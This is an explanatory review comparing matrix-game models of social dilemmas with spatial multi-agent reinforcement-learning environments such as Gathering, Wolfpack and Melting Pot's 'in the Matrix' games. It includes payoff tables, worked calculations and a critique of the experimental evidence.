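# Spatially and temporally extended multi-agent environments compared with matrix games: what social behaviour they elicit and what they miss

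## Matrix games, Markov games and what space and time add

In a social dilemma, temptation or fear can lead each individual not to cooperate, although everyone would do better if everyone cooperated. Fishers who share a stock face such a dilemma, as do farmers who share the upkeep of an irrigation canal. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have long studied social dilemmas with matrix games, in which each player makes one choice from a short list (usually "cooperate" or "defect") and a table gives the payoffs. Over roughly the past decade, machine-learning researchers have also built dilemmas into small video-game worlds. Several artificial agents move about a shared map for hundreds of steps, see only part of it, and have to learn how to cooperate or defect before they can do either. Melting Pot, from the AI company DeepMind, is a suite of more than fifty such worlds.

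A map with apple trees and a river takes far more work to build and far more computation to train agents on than a table of four numbers, so it is worth using only if it produces behaviour that the table could not. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) accepted this standard when they introduced the approach in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, writing that the richer models "would not be especially useful" if they merely led to the same conclusions as matrix games.

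### Four payoffs and three games

With two players and two choices, a symmetric matrix game has four payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. S, the "sucker" payoff, goes to a cooperator whose partner defects. T, the temptation, goes to the partner who defected. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma when the four numbers satisfy these inequalities, which they take from Michael Macy and Andreas Flache:

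1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an arrangement in which the players take turns exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. The first is greed: exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one. The second is fear: against a defector, defecting is the safer choice.

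The fourth condition distinguishes the three classic games. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only player 2 defects | Only player 1 defects | Both defect | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |
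| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Chicken has greed without fear, because each player wants to defect while the other cooperates, but mutual defection is the worst outcome. Stag Hunt has fear without greed, because a player who is sure the other will cooperate has no reason to defect, but one who is unsure may defect. Real players seldom have identical payoffs, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) restates the conditions for each player separately in games where payoffs differ.

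### What a richer matrix game can already do

The fair comparison for a 1,000-step video game is the matrix game as game theorists now use it, with repetition, more players and the means to punish. They moved beyond a single choice between two options long ago, and comparing the video game with that would overstate its advantages.

Repetition lets players respond to earlier moves. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 5. A payoff one round later counts γ times as much as a payoff now, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient players. If both players use "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now yields 5, then 1 in every later round,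 for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). The two totals are equal at γ = 1/2, so players can sustain cooperation when γ is at least 1/2. "Tit-for-tat", which copies the other player's last move, punishes a single defection for only one round and needs γ of at least 2/3 to sustain cooperation.

The general result behind these examples is the folk theorem. Under mild conditions, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any division of the payoffs that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could inflict. The theorem therefore does not predict which of these outcomes will occur in a repeated dilemma. A player that ignores the past, however, can sustain only mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported cooperation rate measures the agents' memory and discount factor at least as much as their learning algorithm. The same caution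 applies to cooperation rates in spatial games.

With more than two players, the payoff table becomes unwieldy because it needs a dimension for each player. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, avoids this by plotting two curves, one for a player's payoff from cooperating and one for its payoff from defecting, against the number of other players who cooperate. In a five-player game, for example, a cooperator might earn 2l and a defector 2l + 3 when l of the other four players cooperate.

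| Other players who cooperate (l) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Payoff for defecting | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The defector's curve is always 3 above the cooperator's, so each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. Yet all five players get 8 each if they all cooperate and only 3 each if they all defect. The gap at the left end of the diagram (3 against 0) represents fear, and the gap at the right end (11 against 8) represents greed. A player who switches to cooperation loses 3 but adds 2 to each of the other four players' payoffs, so the group gains 5 overall.

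A punishment stage, in which every player sees the others' choices and can pay 1 to take 2 away from any defector, can remove the incentive to defect. Two fines reduce the payoff of a lone defector among four cooperators from 11 to 7, below the 8 it would have earned by cooperating. However, each cooperator would prefer that someone else pay for the fine, and in a game played once a purely self-interested player will not pay at all. Further rounds or a preference for fairness can give players a reason to pay. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) starts from a well-known economic model in which people dislike earning less than others and, somewhat less strongly, dislike earning more. Such people will pay to punish free riders, and economists have used the model to explain behaviour in laboratory games, including public-goods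 games.

Leibo and colleagues cite research that adds reputation, norm enforcement, emotions, social networks and spatial structure to matrix games. A matrix game can therefore even have a kind of space, with players on a lattice who meet only their neighbours. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms that sustain cooperation, notes that most of these mechanisms turn the one-shot dilemma into a game with several moves in sequence. A behaviour seen on a map therefore can't be attributed to the map if a repeated game with fines would also have produced it.

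### Markov games

A Markov game moves through many states, and each new state depends on the last one and on what all the players did. Game theorists call the same object a stochastic game. It is partially observable when players see only part of the state. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, define the version for N players that Melting Pot uses. Its parts, in slightly simplified notation, are:

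- a finite set of states s, each a complete description of the world at one moment;
- an observation o_i = O(s, i), which is what player i sees of state s;
- a set of actions, from which all players choose at once, giving a joint action a = (a_1, …, a_N);
- a transition rule Pr(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the players take joint action a in state s;
- a reward r_i(s, a) for each player i.

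A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. In Melting Pot it may draw on the agent's whole history of observations and actions. In the 2017 work it used the current observation alone, and an agent of that kind can retaliate only if the map still shows what the other player did. Given everyone's policies, player i's long-run payoff is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

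V_i = E[ r_i(s_0, a_0) + γ r_i(s_1, a_1) + γ² r_i(s_2, a_2) + … ]

Here the subscripts on s and a count time steps, and E denotes the average over chance.

An ordinary matrix game is a special case of a Markov game, with a single state, full visibility and two actions. A repeated matrix game is also a Markov game, with the record of past moves as its state. Spatial environments differ from these simpler models in how much structure lies between a decision and its payoff.

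That structure changes what the discount factor γ means. In a repeated game it applies once per decision, whereas on a map it applies once per step, and one decision to cooperate may take many steps to carry out. Both the 2017 experiments and the standard Melting Pot agents use 0.99 per step, which would make agents patient if it applied per round. But if each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma above took 70 steps, the discount per round would be 0.99 to the 70th power, or about 0.49, just below the minimum grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation.

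### How the agents learn

Researchers cannot work out good policies for these worlds by hand, so they let the agents find them by reinforcement learning. An agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to earn more. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides the methods into two families. Value-based methods such as Q-learning keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that will follow taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves this estimate part of the way towards the reward it just received plus γ times the highest estimate for any action in the next state, and it comes to prefer actions with high estimates. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to high returns more probable. When the observation is an image, a neural network replaces the table of values or the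 list of rules.

Most of the agents in the spatial literature are independent learners. Each runs its own single-agent algorithm and treats the other players as part of the environment. Q-learning provably converges on the best policy for a lone learner in an environment with finitely many states, but the proof assumes that the environment's rules don't change, which fails when other players are also learning. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating others as part of the environment is correct when their policies are fixed, but not while everyone is changing at once. Leibo and colleagues called the resulting instability "a feature, not a bug", since they wanted to describe what a given learning rule leads to rather than prescribe what players should do. That is a reasonable position, but it makes a failure to cooperate harder to interpret. The incentives may be at fault, or the agents may never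 have discovered the cooperative behaviour.

### Finding the dilemma inside a Markov game

No button in a Markov game carries the label "cooperate", so researchers have to establish by measurement that a given world poses a social dilemma at all. Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperating and one defecting, whose long-run payoffs satisfy the four inequalities from at least one starting state. They measure the payoffs in steps:

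1. They train agents under varied conditions, some of which favour cooperation and some defection.
2. They sort the trained policies into cooperators and defectors by some observable measure of behaviour.
3. They draw policies from the two sets, play them against each other for whole episodes, and record the rewards.
4. They average the rewards for each type of pairing until the figures settle, which gives estimates of R, P, S and T.

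The result is an empirical payoff matrix. Suppose two peaceful policies collect 300 apples each in an episode, two aggressive policies collect 100 each, and an aggressive policy paired with a peaceful one collects 400 while the peaceful one collects none. The matrix is then the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first table, with every payoff multiplied by 100.

Step 2 explains why cooperativeness is a property of policies in these worlds. Only a pattern of behaviour over many steps can be cooperative or selfish, not a single action such as turning left. Cooperativeness also comes in degrees. For example, if researchers measure aggressiveness by how often a player fires a beam at its rival, trained agents will spread out along a scale. The researchers then have to choose one threshold below which a policy counts as cooperating and another above which it counts as defecting, with policies in between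 counting as neither.

This leaves the experimenter considerable discretion. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes the procedure as restricting each player to a choice between fixed policies, which can leave out policies that matter. For example, a third policy that harvests peacefully but attacks aggressors might change every player's incentives, yet it would not appear in a two-by-two matrix. Many different environments can also yield the same matrix, so the matrix shows that a dilemma exists but not how agents will behave in it.

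For more than two players, Hughes and colleagues replaced the payoff matrix with a measured Schelling diagram. It plots the average payoff of cooperators, R_c(l + 1), and of defectors, R_d(l), when l of the other players cooperate; the extra 1 counts the cooperator itself. The researchers made some agents cooperate or defect by changing the environment, rather than classifying policies after training. In a harvesting game, a commons dilemma in which an individual gains by depleting something everyone shares, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. In a river-cleaning game, they took away some agents' ability to clean. This game is a public-goods dilemma, in which an individual gives up reward to provide something everyone shares.

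*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still uses this method. It created cooperators and defectors by telling copies of one language model to care either about the group or about their own score, then plotted the diagram for teams of five. In the harvesting world, defecting scored higher at every point, as in the worked example above. In the cleaning world, an agent scored higher by defecting if its four teammates cooperated, but higher by cooperating if they all defected, because no apples grow unless somebody cleans. This is the pattern of Chicken, which has greed without fear. The paper ran only three random seeds for each team composition, so the shape of the curves is more reliable than their exact height.

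### Five omissions, and how serious they are

The case for going to all this trouble rests on five features of real social dilemmas which, according to Leibo and colleagues, matrix games leave out:

1. Real dilemmas extend over time.
2. "Cooperate" and "defect" are labels for policies that carry out a strategic decision.
3. Cooperativeness may be a matter of degree.
4. Decisions are only roughly simultaneous, so that each player can see something of what the other is starting to do and respond.
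5. Players must decide with partial information about the world and about one another.

All five differences hold for the one-shot matrix game, but fewer hold for its richer versions. Repeated games extend over time, and public-goods games often let players contribute any amount, so cooperation can vary in degree. Games with sequential moves let one player react to another, and theorists have analysed repeated games in which players see only a noisy or private signal of what the others did. The second difference is the hardest to reproduce. In a matrix game, however elaborate, a player cooperates just by choosing to. In a spatial environment, it must also learn how to cooperate, usually while still learning whether cooperation pays, and one of cooperation and defection may be much harder to learn than the other.

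Leibo and colleagues argue that no adjustment of the payoffs in a matrix game can reproduce such a difference in learning difficulty. A modeller could instead give one of the two actions a slower learning rate, but would have to know in advance which action to slow down and by how much. In a spatial environment, the layout and rules determine this. Their evidence comes from two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, which have the same type of payoff matrix but differ in which behaviour is hard to learn.

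### The engine and the usual format

DeepMind's researchers build most of these worlds with Lab2D, an engine for two-dimensional grid environments that Beattie, Köppe and colleagues released for multi-agent research in *DeepMind Lab2D* (2020). A Lab2D world is a stack of grids, or layers. Pieces occupy positions given by two coordinates and a layer, with at most one piece per position. Each piece faces north, east, south or west and has a state that fixes its appearance, layer, groups and behaviour. Designers write most of the rules as callbacks, small functions that the engine runs when an event occurs. For example, when a player's piece enters the same square as an apple on another layer, the engine raises a contact event, and a callback can remove the apple and give the player the reward. The engine can also find the first piece along a straight line, which is useful for beam weapons,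 or every piece within an area, which is useful for rules about nearby apples.

The core of the Lab2D engine is written in C++ for speed, and designers script individual levels in Lua, a lighter language. Beattie and colleagues report that a test with two agents acting at random ran at 250,000 frames per second on a single processor core, so simulation took almost no time compared with training. They argue that two-dimensional worlds are easier to understand, easier to program and need little computing power to run with many players, "at very little, if any, loss of expressiveness". The last claim is a judgement that they support with precedents but not with a direct comparison with three-dimensional worlds. Humans and artificial agents can play in the same game, and the designer can give each player its own view, with some things hidden.

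Melting Pot adds a common format, which *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes for the enlarged suite. A world without its players is called a substrate. By default, an agent sees a window of 11 by 11 squares that moves and turns with it, covering nine rows ahead, one behind and five columns to either side. Each square is 8 by 8 pixels, so the input is a colour image of 88 by 88 pixels, and the agent has to learn which shapes are apples and which are rivals. It can step forward, backward, left or right, and turn left or right. Most substrates add one or two actions, such as firing a beam that fines another player or temporarily freezes or removes them.

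Episodes commonly last about 1,000 steps, as in both the 2017 experiments and the 2018 harvesting game. Some substrates run longer, such as Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-planting game for sixteen players that lasts 2,000 steps. A player in a matrix game normally knows the payoff table from the start, whereas an agent in a Melting Pot substrate isn't given the rules. It starts with pixels and a reward signal, and has to discover by trial that it faces a dilemma.

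## Gathering and Wolfpack: one payoff matrix, opposite behaviour

Leibo and colleagues used two small games to make the first case for spatial environments. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can shoot each other out of the game for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if they are close together when one of them catches it. Both games can produce the payoff matrix of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a modeller working only with matrices would treat them alike. But agents with larger neural networks were less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

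### The rules and the learners

A player in Gathering earns 1 point for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the map for a set time. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself until the rival returns. The researchers measured aggression by beam use, the number of times an agent fired, including misses, divided by the time both players were on the map.

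In Wolfpack, either wolf can capture the prey by touching it. If the other wolf is within a set distance, the capture radius, both receive a "team" reward. Otherwise, the catcher receives a smaller "lone" reward and its partner receives nothing. The rationale is that a single wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, whereas two can guard it. The measure of defection here is two minus the average number of wolves per capture, which equals the share of lone captures. If both wolves are present at 30 of 40 captures, the average is 1.75 and the measure is 0.25.

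Each agent learned independently with its own deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning that took the current image as input. The image covered 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and the agent chose among eight actions: four steps, two turns, firing the beam and standing still. The default network had two hidden layers of 32 units each, which is very small for the field. The agents acted at random at first, and the share of random actions fell gradually to one in ten. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and each agent learned from a store of its 100,000 most recent steps, or about 100 episodes.

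### Scarcity, removal time and the group bonus

The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player was removed from the game after two beam hits, and trained agents for 40 million steps in each version of Gathering. Agents fired their beams often where apples were scarce or removal was long, and seldom where apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early and mostly persisted. When an agent's beam use changed with further training, it nearly always increased.

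A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a patch yields one apple every five steps and two players share it equally, so each gets 0.1 apples per step. A player who removes its rival for 25 steps gains 2.5 extra apples. If it spends 10 steps lining up the two shots and picks nothing in that time, it loses 1 apple, so the attack is worthwhile. If the rival were removed for only 5 steps, the attacker would gain half an apple, less than it lost. Where apples grow back faster than one player can pick them, removing the rival gains nothing. Leibo and colleagues found that agents in such "paradisiacal" settings did not learn to attack, however much weight they gave to future rewards.

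In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for joint captures led to more of them, as did a larger capture radius. The effect of the radius is harder to interpret than that of the bonus, because the radius also determines which captures count as joint. A larger radius would make two wolves score as more cooperative even if they hunted exactly as before.

The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. Sometimes they met first and then hunted together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for the other. A matrix game would record both as "cooperate", but they are different skills. A wolf that learned to meet its partner first may coordinate poorly with one that learned to wait at the prey.

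Apart from that detail, a matrix game could have shown most of this. A modeller who believes that scarcity raises the temptation to attack can raise T in the payoff matrix, and one who believes in a group bonus can raise R. On the map, the payoffs follow from how fast apples grow and how long an attack takes. That is useful, but it doesn't yet lead to a conclusion that couldn't be drawn from the matrix.

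### From trained agents to payoff matrices

To find out what kind of dilemma each game contained, Leibo and colleagues estimated an empirical payoff matrix for every version. In Gathering, they treated policies trained where apples were plentiful and removal was short as cooperators, and policies trained where apples were scarce and removal was long as defectors. For each round of matches, they drew a cooperator and a defector for each of the two player positions and played one episode per pairing. They classified the matrix for each combination of apple growth and removal time by the greed and fear incentives in its payoffs.

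Some combinations posed no dilemma, and most of the rest were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. Fear arose because two aggressive players tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never had any.

For Wolfpack, the cooperators came from worlds with a large radius and bonus, and the defectors from worlds with a small radius and bonus. The resulting matrices included all three classic games: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. According to the paper's introduction, both Gathering and Wolfpack have Prisoner's Dilemma matrices, but Wolfpack has them only in some settings, which affects how to interpret the main result.

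### Larger networks, opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the environment. They varied the discount factor, the amount of past experience each agent stored (100,000 or a million steps) and the number of hidden units in the network.

| Change to the agents | Beam use in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor (more patience) | More | More |
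| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

Only network size had opposite effects in the two games. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, adds that the larger network was more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity tested.

Their explanation is that a larger network makes the harder skill easier to learn, and that skill is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. In Gathering, picking apples peacefully hardly depends on where the other player is. Attacking requires an agent to find a moving rival, face it and hit it twice, and a small network may never learn to do this well. In Wolfpack, a wolf can ignore its partner when it chases the prey alone, but hunting together requires it to act differently according to whether its partner is near.

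More patient agents defected more in both games, although patience helps to sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For Gathering, the researchers suggest that an attack sacrifices some reward now for extra apples later. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 of an apple now. At 0.9 it is worth only 0.07, so an agent has little reason to attack. Agents that react only to the current image also can't remember who attacked them, which removes most of the retaliation that would otherwise deter patient agents. The researchers don't explain the Wolfpack result, which is more puzzling. Waiting for a partner also means giving up reward now for more later, so one would expect patient wolves to wait.

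To explain the effect of the store's size, the researchers suggest that more experience of the other agent helps a player dodge the beam in Gathering more than it helps the player aim, and that it helps wolves learn to coordinate. But a larger store also holds older experience, from when the other agent behaved differently. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) warn in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that outdated experience can confuse agents that learn side by side. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having more experience from the effect of having older experience.

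### How far the comparison holds

Wolfpack's variety of payoff matrices weakens the claim that identical incentives led to opposite behaviour. If larger networks simply come closer to whatever the incentives favour, they would defect more in a Prisoner's Dilemma, as in Gathering, but could cooperate more in a Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. If the Wolfpack results came largely from Stag Hunt settings, payoff differences that a matrix game could represent might explain part of the reversal.

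Leibo and colleagues do not report the network-size results separately for the settings in which Wolfpack was a Prisoner's Dilemma. A stricter test would choose one setting of each game with nearly the same four payoffs and vary only network size. If larger networks still hunted together more often in a Wolfpack that was a Prisoner's Dilemma, the incentives could not explain it. For now, the difficulty of the two skills is the more natural explanation, but the experiment has not isolated it. The researchers also did not measure the skills directly, for instance by checking whether small networks aimed badly or hardly tried to aim.

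A separate problem is that the researchers sorted policies by the environment in which they were learned, whereas the formal definition of a sequential social dilemma sorts them by how aggressively they behave. An agent trained where apples are plentiful may be peaceful but also poor at finding apples where they are scarce. Matching it against an agent trained where apples are scarce would then compare foraging skill as well as aggression, making the measured temptation to defect too large or too small.

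Wang and colleagues avoided this by keeping the world fixed and changing the agents' rewards. They trained selfish agents on their own reward alone, and cooperative agents on their own reward plus half of their partner's. They then blended the two policies in steps of a tenth and played the blends against one another. Whatever the partner did, an agent earned more by being less cooperative, but the pair earned more in total as both became more cooperative. This is again a Prisoner's Dilemma, found with a different way of making cooperators and a considerably larger network, so the dilemma in Gathering doesn't depend on the 2017 sorting. However, Wang and colleagues tested only one version of the game, with episodes of at most 100 steps.

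A payoff matrix built from policies that did not learn together has another source of error. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which shares three authors with the original study, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed. They compared agents' returns with their training partners and with partners from other runs. In a laser-tag game on a small, almost fully visible map, the average return was 30.44 with training partners and 20.03 with partners from other runs, a loss of 34%. On the largest map the loss was 72%. The agents had learned habits that suited one particular partner. In a version of Gathering without the beam, the loss was only 0.3%, presumably because players who only pick apples hardly need to adjust to each other.

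That result suggests that the peaceful cell of Gathering's payoff matrix is reliable and the cells with shooting are less so. The problem may be worse in Wolfpack. If a wolf that learned to wait at the prey is paired with one that learned to look for its partner first, both may earn less than they did in training, which would make the estimate of R too low. That would exaggerate greed and could make a Stag Hunt look like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Lanctot and colleagues did not test Wolfpack, so the size of any error is unknown.

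### Is difficulty part of the dilemma?

A critic could accept that difficulty explains the result and still object that the result isn't about social dilemmas. If a small network leaves its rival alone because it can't aim, its behaviour reflects a lack of skill rather than restraint and shouldn't be called cooperative.

Leibo and colleagues reply that this difficulty is part of real dilemmas, and that a partner determined to defect can add to it. Cooperation and defection may also both require coordination. For example, someone has to stand aside to let another person through a narrow corridor, but blocking the corridor also takes some coordination. On this view, a modeller should ask whether a real situation resembles Gathering, where cooperation is the easy default, or Wolfpack, where defection is.

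The reply rebuts the charge of irrelevance. A village may fail to build a shared canal because nobody knows how to organise the work, even if everyone would gladly contribute, and someone using only a payoff table would misdiagnose the problem. But the modeller now has to base the order of difficulty in the model on evidence about the real case, because what is hard for a network with 32 units per layer need not be hard for a person or a wolf.

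The researchers' two descriptions of their agents are in tension. In the paper, they say the model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", not through conscious deliberation. In the announcement, Leibo and colleagues say the trained agents approximate economists' rational agent, *homo economicus*, and suggest using them to test policies. The habit account fits the evidence better. Two agents with the same incentives behaved differently because one had a larger network, which is hard to reconcile with both having worked out their best course of action.

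### Later work with stronger learners

In the second half of their study, Wang and colleagues trained the cooperative and selfish policies in advance, so agents no longer had to learn the two skills and the decision together. They then added a recurrent network, which can use a sequence of past images, to estimate how cooperative the partner was from its last 50 steps. In Gathering, the network relied mainly on how often the partner fired. The agent responded with a policy slightly more cooperative than the one it detected, a form of tit-for-tat. Two such agents reached full cooperation even when both started out defecting. When agents already had both skills and some memory of the partner, the game on the map worked much like a repeated matrix game in which players have to infer each other's moves. The behaviour of the 2017 agents therefore depended a good deal on their learning the skills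 from scratch and having no memory.

*Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Ji, Qin and Lei, 2023), a student project at ETH Zurich, tested a central planner that gives agents extra reward to steer them towards cooperation. The project rebuilt Gathering and Wolfpack with a newer policy-gradient algorithm and networks with memory. Networks without memory failed to learn a working policy. In a matrix Prisoner's Dilemma, agents learned to defect without the planner, and the planner raised cooperation to 100%. In Gathering and Wolfpack, it made no detectable difference to cooperation. The comparison is not quite fair, because the planner could give up to 3 points per decision in the matrix game but only 0.05 per step in the other two.

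Their Wolfpack result is informative even without the planner. A joint capture gave each wolf 5 points, a lone capture gave the catcher 1, and each step without food deducted 0.05. Ignoring discounting, a wolf beside the prey could wait nearly 80 steps for its partner and still score more than by capturing it alone. Yet the wolves captured the prey together in only about a fifth of episodes or fewer. A stronger learner than the one from 2017 still mostly failed to wait when the incentives favoured it, which supports the view that joint hunting is hard to learn. The support is weak because this is a course project with altered rules and a single training run for most settings.

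Other researchers have found that independent learners can learn to hunt together when hunting alone fails. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, trained up to three predators with an improved form of deep Q-learning in an open two-dimensional arena. Predators at least as fast as their prey caught it alone almost every time and gained little from hunting with others. Slower predators rarely succeeded alone, and their success depended heavily on the number of hunters. When two slow predators shared the reward for a catch, one chased the prey while the other took a different route and blocked its escape. When only the predator that caught the prey received the reward, both chased it.

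The researchers confirmed this division of roles by comparing where the predators and prey spent their time. Without sharing, the correlations between the places each predator visited and those the prey visited were 0.83 and 0.78. With sharing, the correlation was 0.65 for the chaser and 0.01 for the blocker. Tsutsui and colleagues conclude that hunting with divided roles needs no sophisticated reasoning about other minds. However, their game offers little temptation to defect, because sharing is automatic and a slow predator seldom eats when it hunts alone. The study shows that simple learners can learn to hunt together, but it leaves open whether they would do so if hunting alone was also rewarded.

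The same is true of later games also called Wolfpack. In *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), at least two hunters must stand next to the prey to capture it, and *Investigating Relational State Abstraction in Collaborative MARL* (2024) uses a similar rule. A lone hunter can't capture prey in these versions, so they test teamwork and no longer pose the original dilemma.

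More recently, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used Gathering to test code written by language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code for ten players, ran it, and improved it three times. The code could read the full state of the game and call ready-made functions for finding paths and aiming the beam, so it started with the skill that had been hard to acquire in 2017. When the models saw only the average reward, they wrote elaborate combat routines. When they also saw measures such as equality and how many players remained active, they wrote code that never fired the beam and divided the map into territories, with each player taking the apples nearest to it.

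Peaceful play and combat yielded almost the same reward in this test. Gemini's programs collected 4.59 apples per step across all ten players with the fuller feedback and 4.58 without it, against 0.77 for a simple Q-learner. All ten players ran the same program, and the models were instructed to maximise the average reward, so no player had a reason to gain by making another worse off. Gallego's result is therefore little evidence about selfish agents. It shows that the ability to aim need not lead to aggression, and that players on a map can keep the peace by dividing the territory, an option that a table with only "cooperate" and "defect" doesn't list separately.

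None of these studies varied network size in both games, so the reversal still rests on the original experiment. Gathering also leaves out an important part of many real conflicts over resources, which is that people can deplete the resource. Its apples grow back on a timer however many the players pick, so players can fight over the supply but can't destroy it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) made each apple's chance of growing back depend on how many apples remained nearby.

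## Matrix games embedded in a map: the "in the Matrix" environments

Researchers built Gathering and Wolfpack first and measured their payoff matrices afterwards, which can introduce errors. In Melting Pot's "in the Matrix" environments, the designer starts with a payoff table, such as that of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the players decide how to play it by moving around a map and collecting items. Because the table is known in advance, any difference in behaviour from the ordinary matrix game must come from the map or from learning to act on it. This family therefore comes closest to a controlled comparison between matrix games and spatially extended environments.

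The family includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt, rock-paper-scissors and several coordination games. In Bach or Stravinsky, one of the coordination games, both players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one.

### How items become a strategy

Each kind of item stands for one choice in the payoff table. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, green items stand for cooperating and red ones for defecting. Every player starts with one item of each kind and collects more by walking over them. A player who wants to settle the game fires a beam at another player. Agapiou and colleagues describe what happens next:

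1. The game divides the number of items of each kind by the player's total. If a player holds ρ_i items of kind i, its weight on choice i is v_i = ρ_i / (ρ_1 + … + ρ_K), where K is the number of kinds. The weights form a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each choice.
2. Each player receives the payoff it would earn on average if both played these mixed strategies. The player who fired counts as the row player and its target as the column player.
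3. Both players leave the map for a while, and their inventories return to one item of each kind.

For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a row player holding three cooperate items and one defect item cooperates with probability 0.75, while a column player holding one cooperate item and three defect items cooperates with probability 0.25.

| Outcome | Probability | Row player's share | Column player's share |
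|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 | 0.1875 × 3 = 0.5625 | 0.1875 × 3 = 0.5625 |
| Only the row player cooperates | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | 0.5625 × 0 = 0 | 0.5625 × 4 = 2.25 |
| Only the column player cooperates | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 0.0625 × 4 = 0.25 | 0.0625 × 0 = 0 |
| Both defect | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 | 0.1875 × 1 = 0.1875 | 0.1875 × 1 = 0.1875 |
| Total | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

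With these payoffs, the sum simplifies to 1 + 3q − p for a player who cooperates with probability p and meets one who cooperates with probability q. Moving from full defection to full cooperation therefore lowers a player's payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3. Melting Pot's table gives 5 points instead of 4 for defecting against a cooperator, but the mechanism is the same.

Players can cooperate to varying degrees in these environments, but a matrix game in which they choose any percentage of cooperation between 0 and 100 would have exactly the same payoffs. The map changes how players arrive at their percentages and what they can learn while doing so.

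### What collecting adds to choosing

A player in a matrix game can commit to an action immediately and without effort, whereas a player on the map must spend time collecting items, each of which adds less to its commitment than the last. A player that starts with one item of each kind has a 75% probability of cooperating after collecting two more cooperate items, 86% after five and 89% after seven, but it can never reach 100%.

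Reversing a strategy takes more items than adopting it in the first place. The row player in the example picked up two items to reach a ratio of three cooperate items to one defect item. To reverse that ratio before the next encounter, it would have to collect eight more defect items, giving it nine against its three cooperate items. A player who learns late that its partner is defecting may do better to accept a bad result and start again with a fresh inventory.

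Time also changes the incentives. Suppose that each item takes 10 steps to collect, and that finding a partner and returning to the map takes another 10. Two players who each collect one defect item earn about 1.67 points each every 20 steps. Two players who each collect five cooperate items earn 2.71 points each, but only every 60 steps, which is little more than half as much per step. The first pair would earn more if they each collected one cooperate item instead, so the dilemma remains. But the time needed to collect items makes strong commitment less rewarding, which the payoff table doesn't show. Embedding a matrix game therefore preserves its payoffs for each encounter, but not necessarily for the whole episode.

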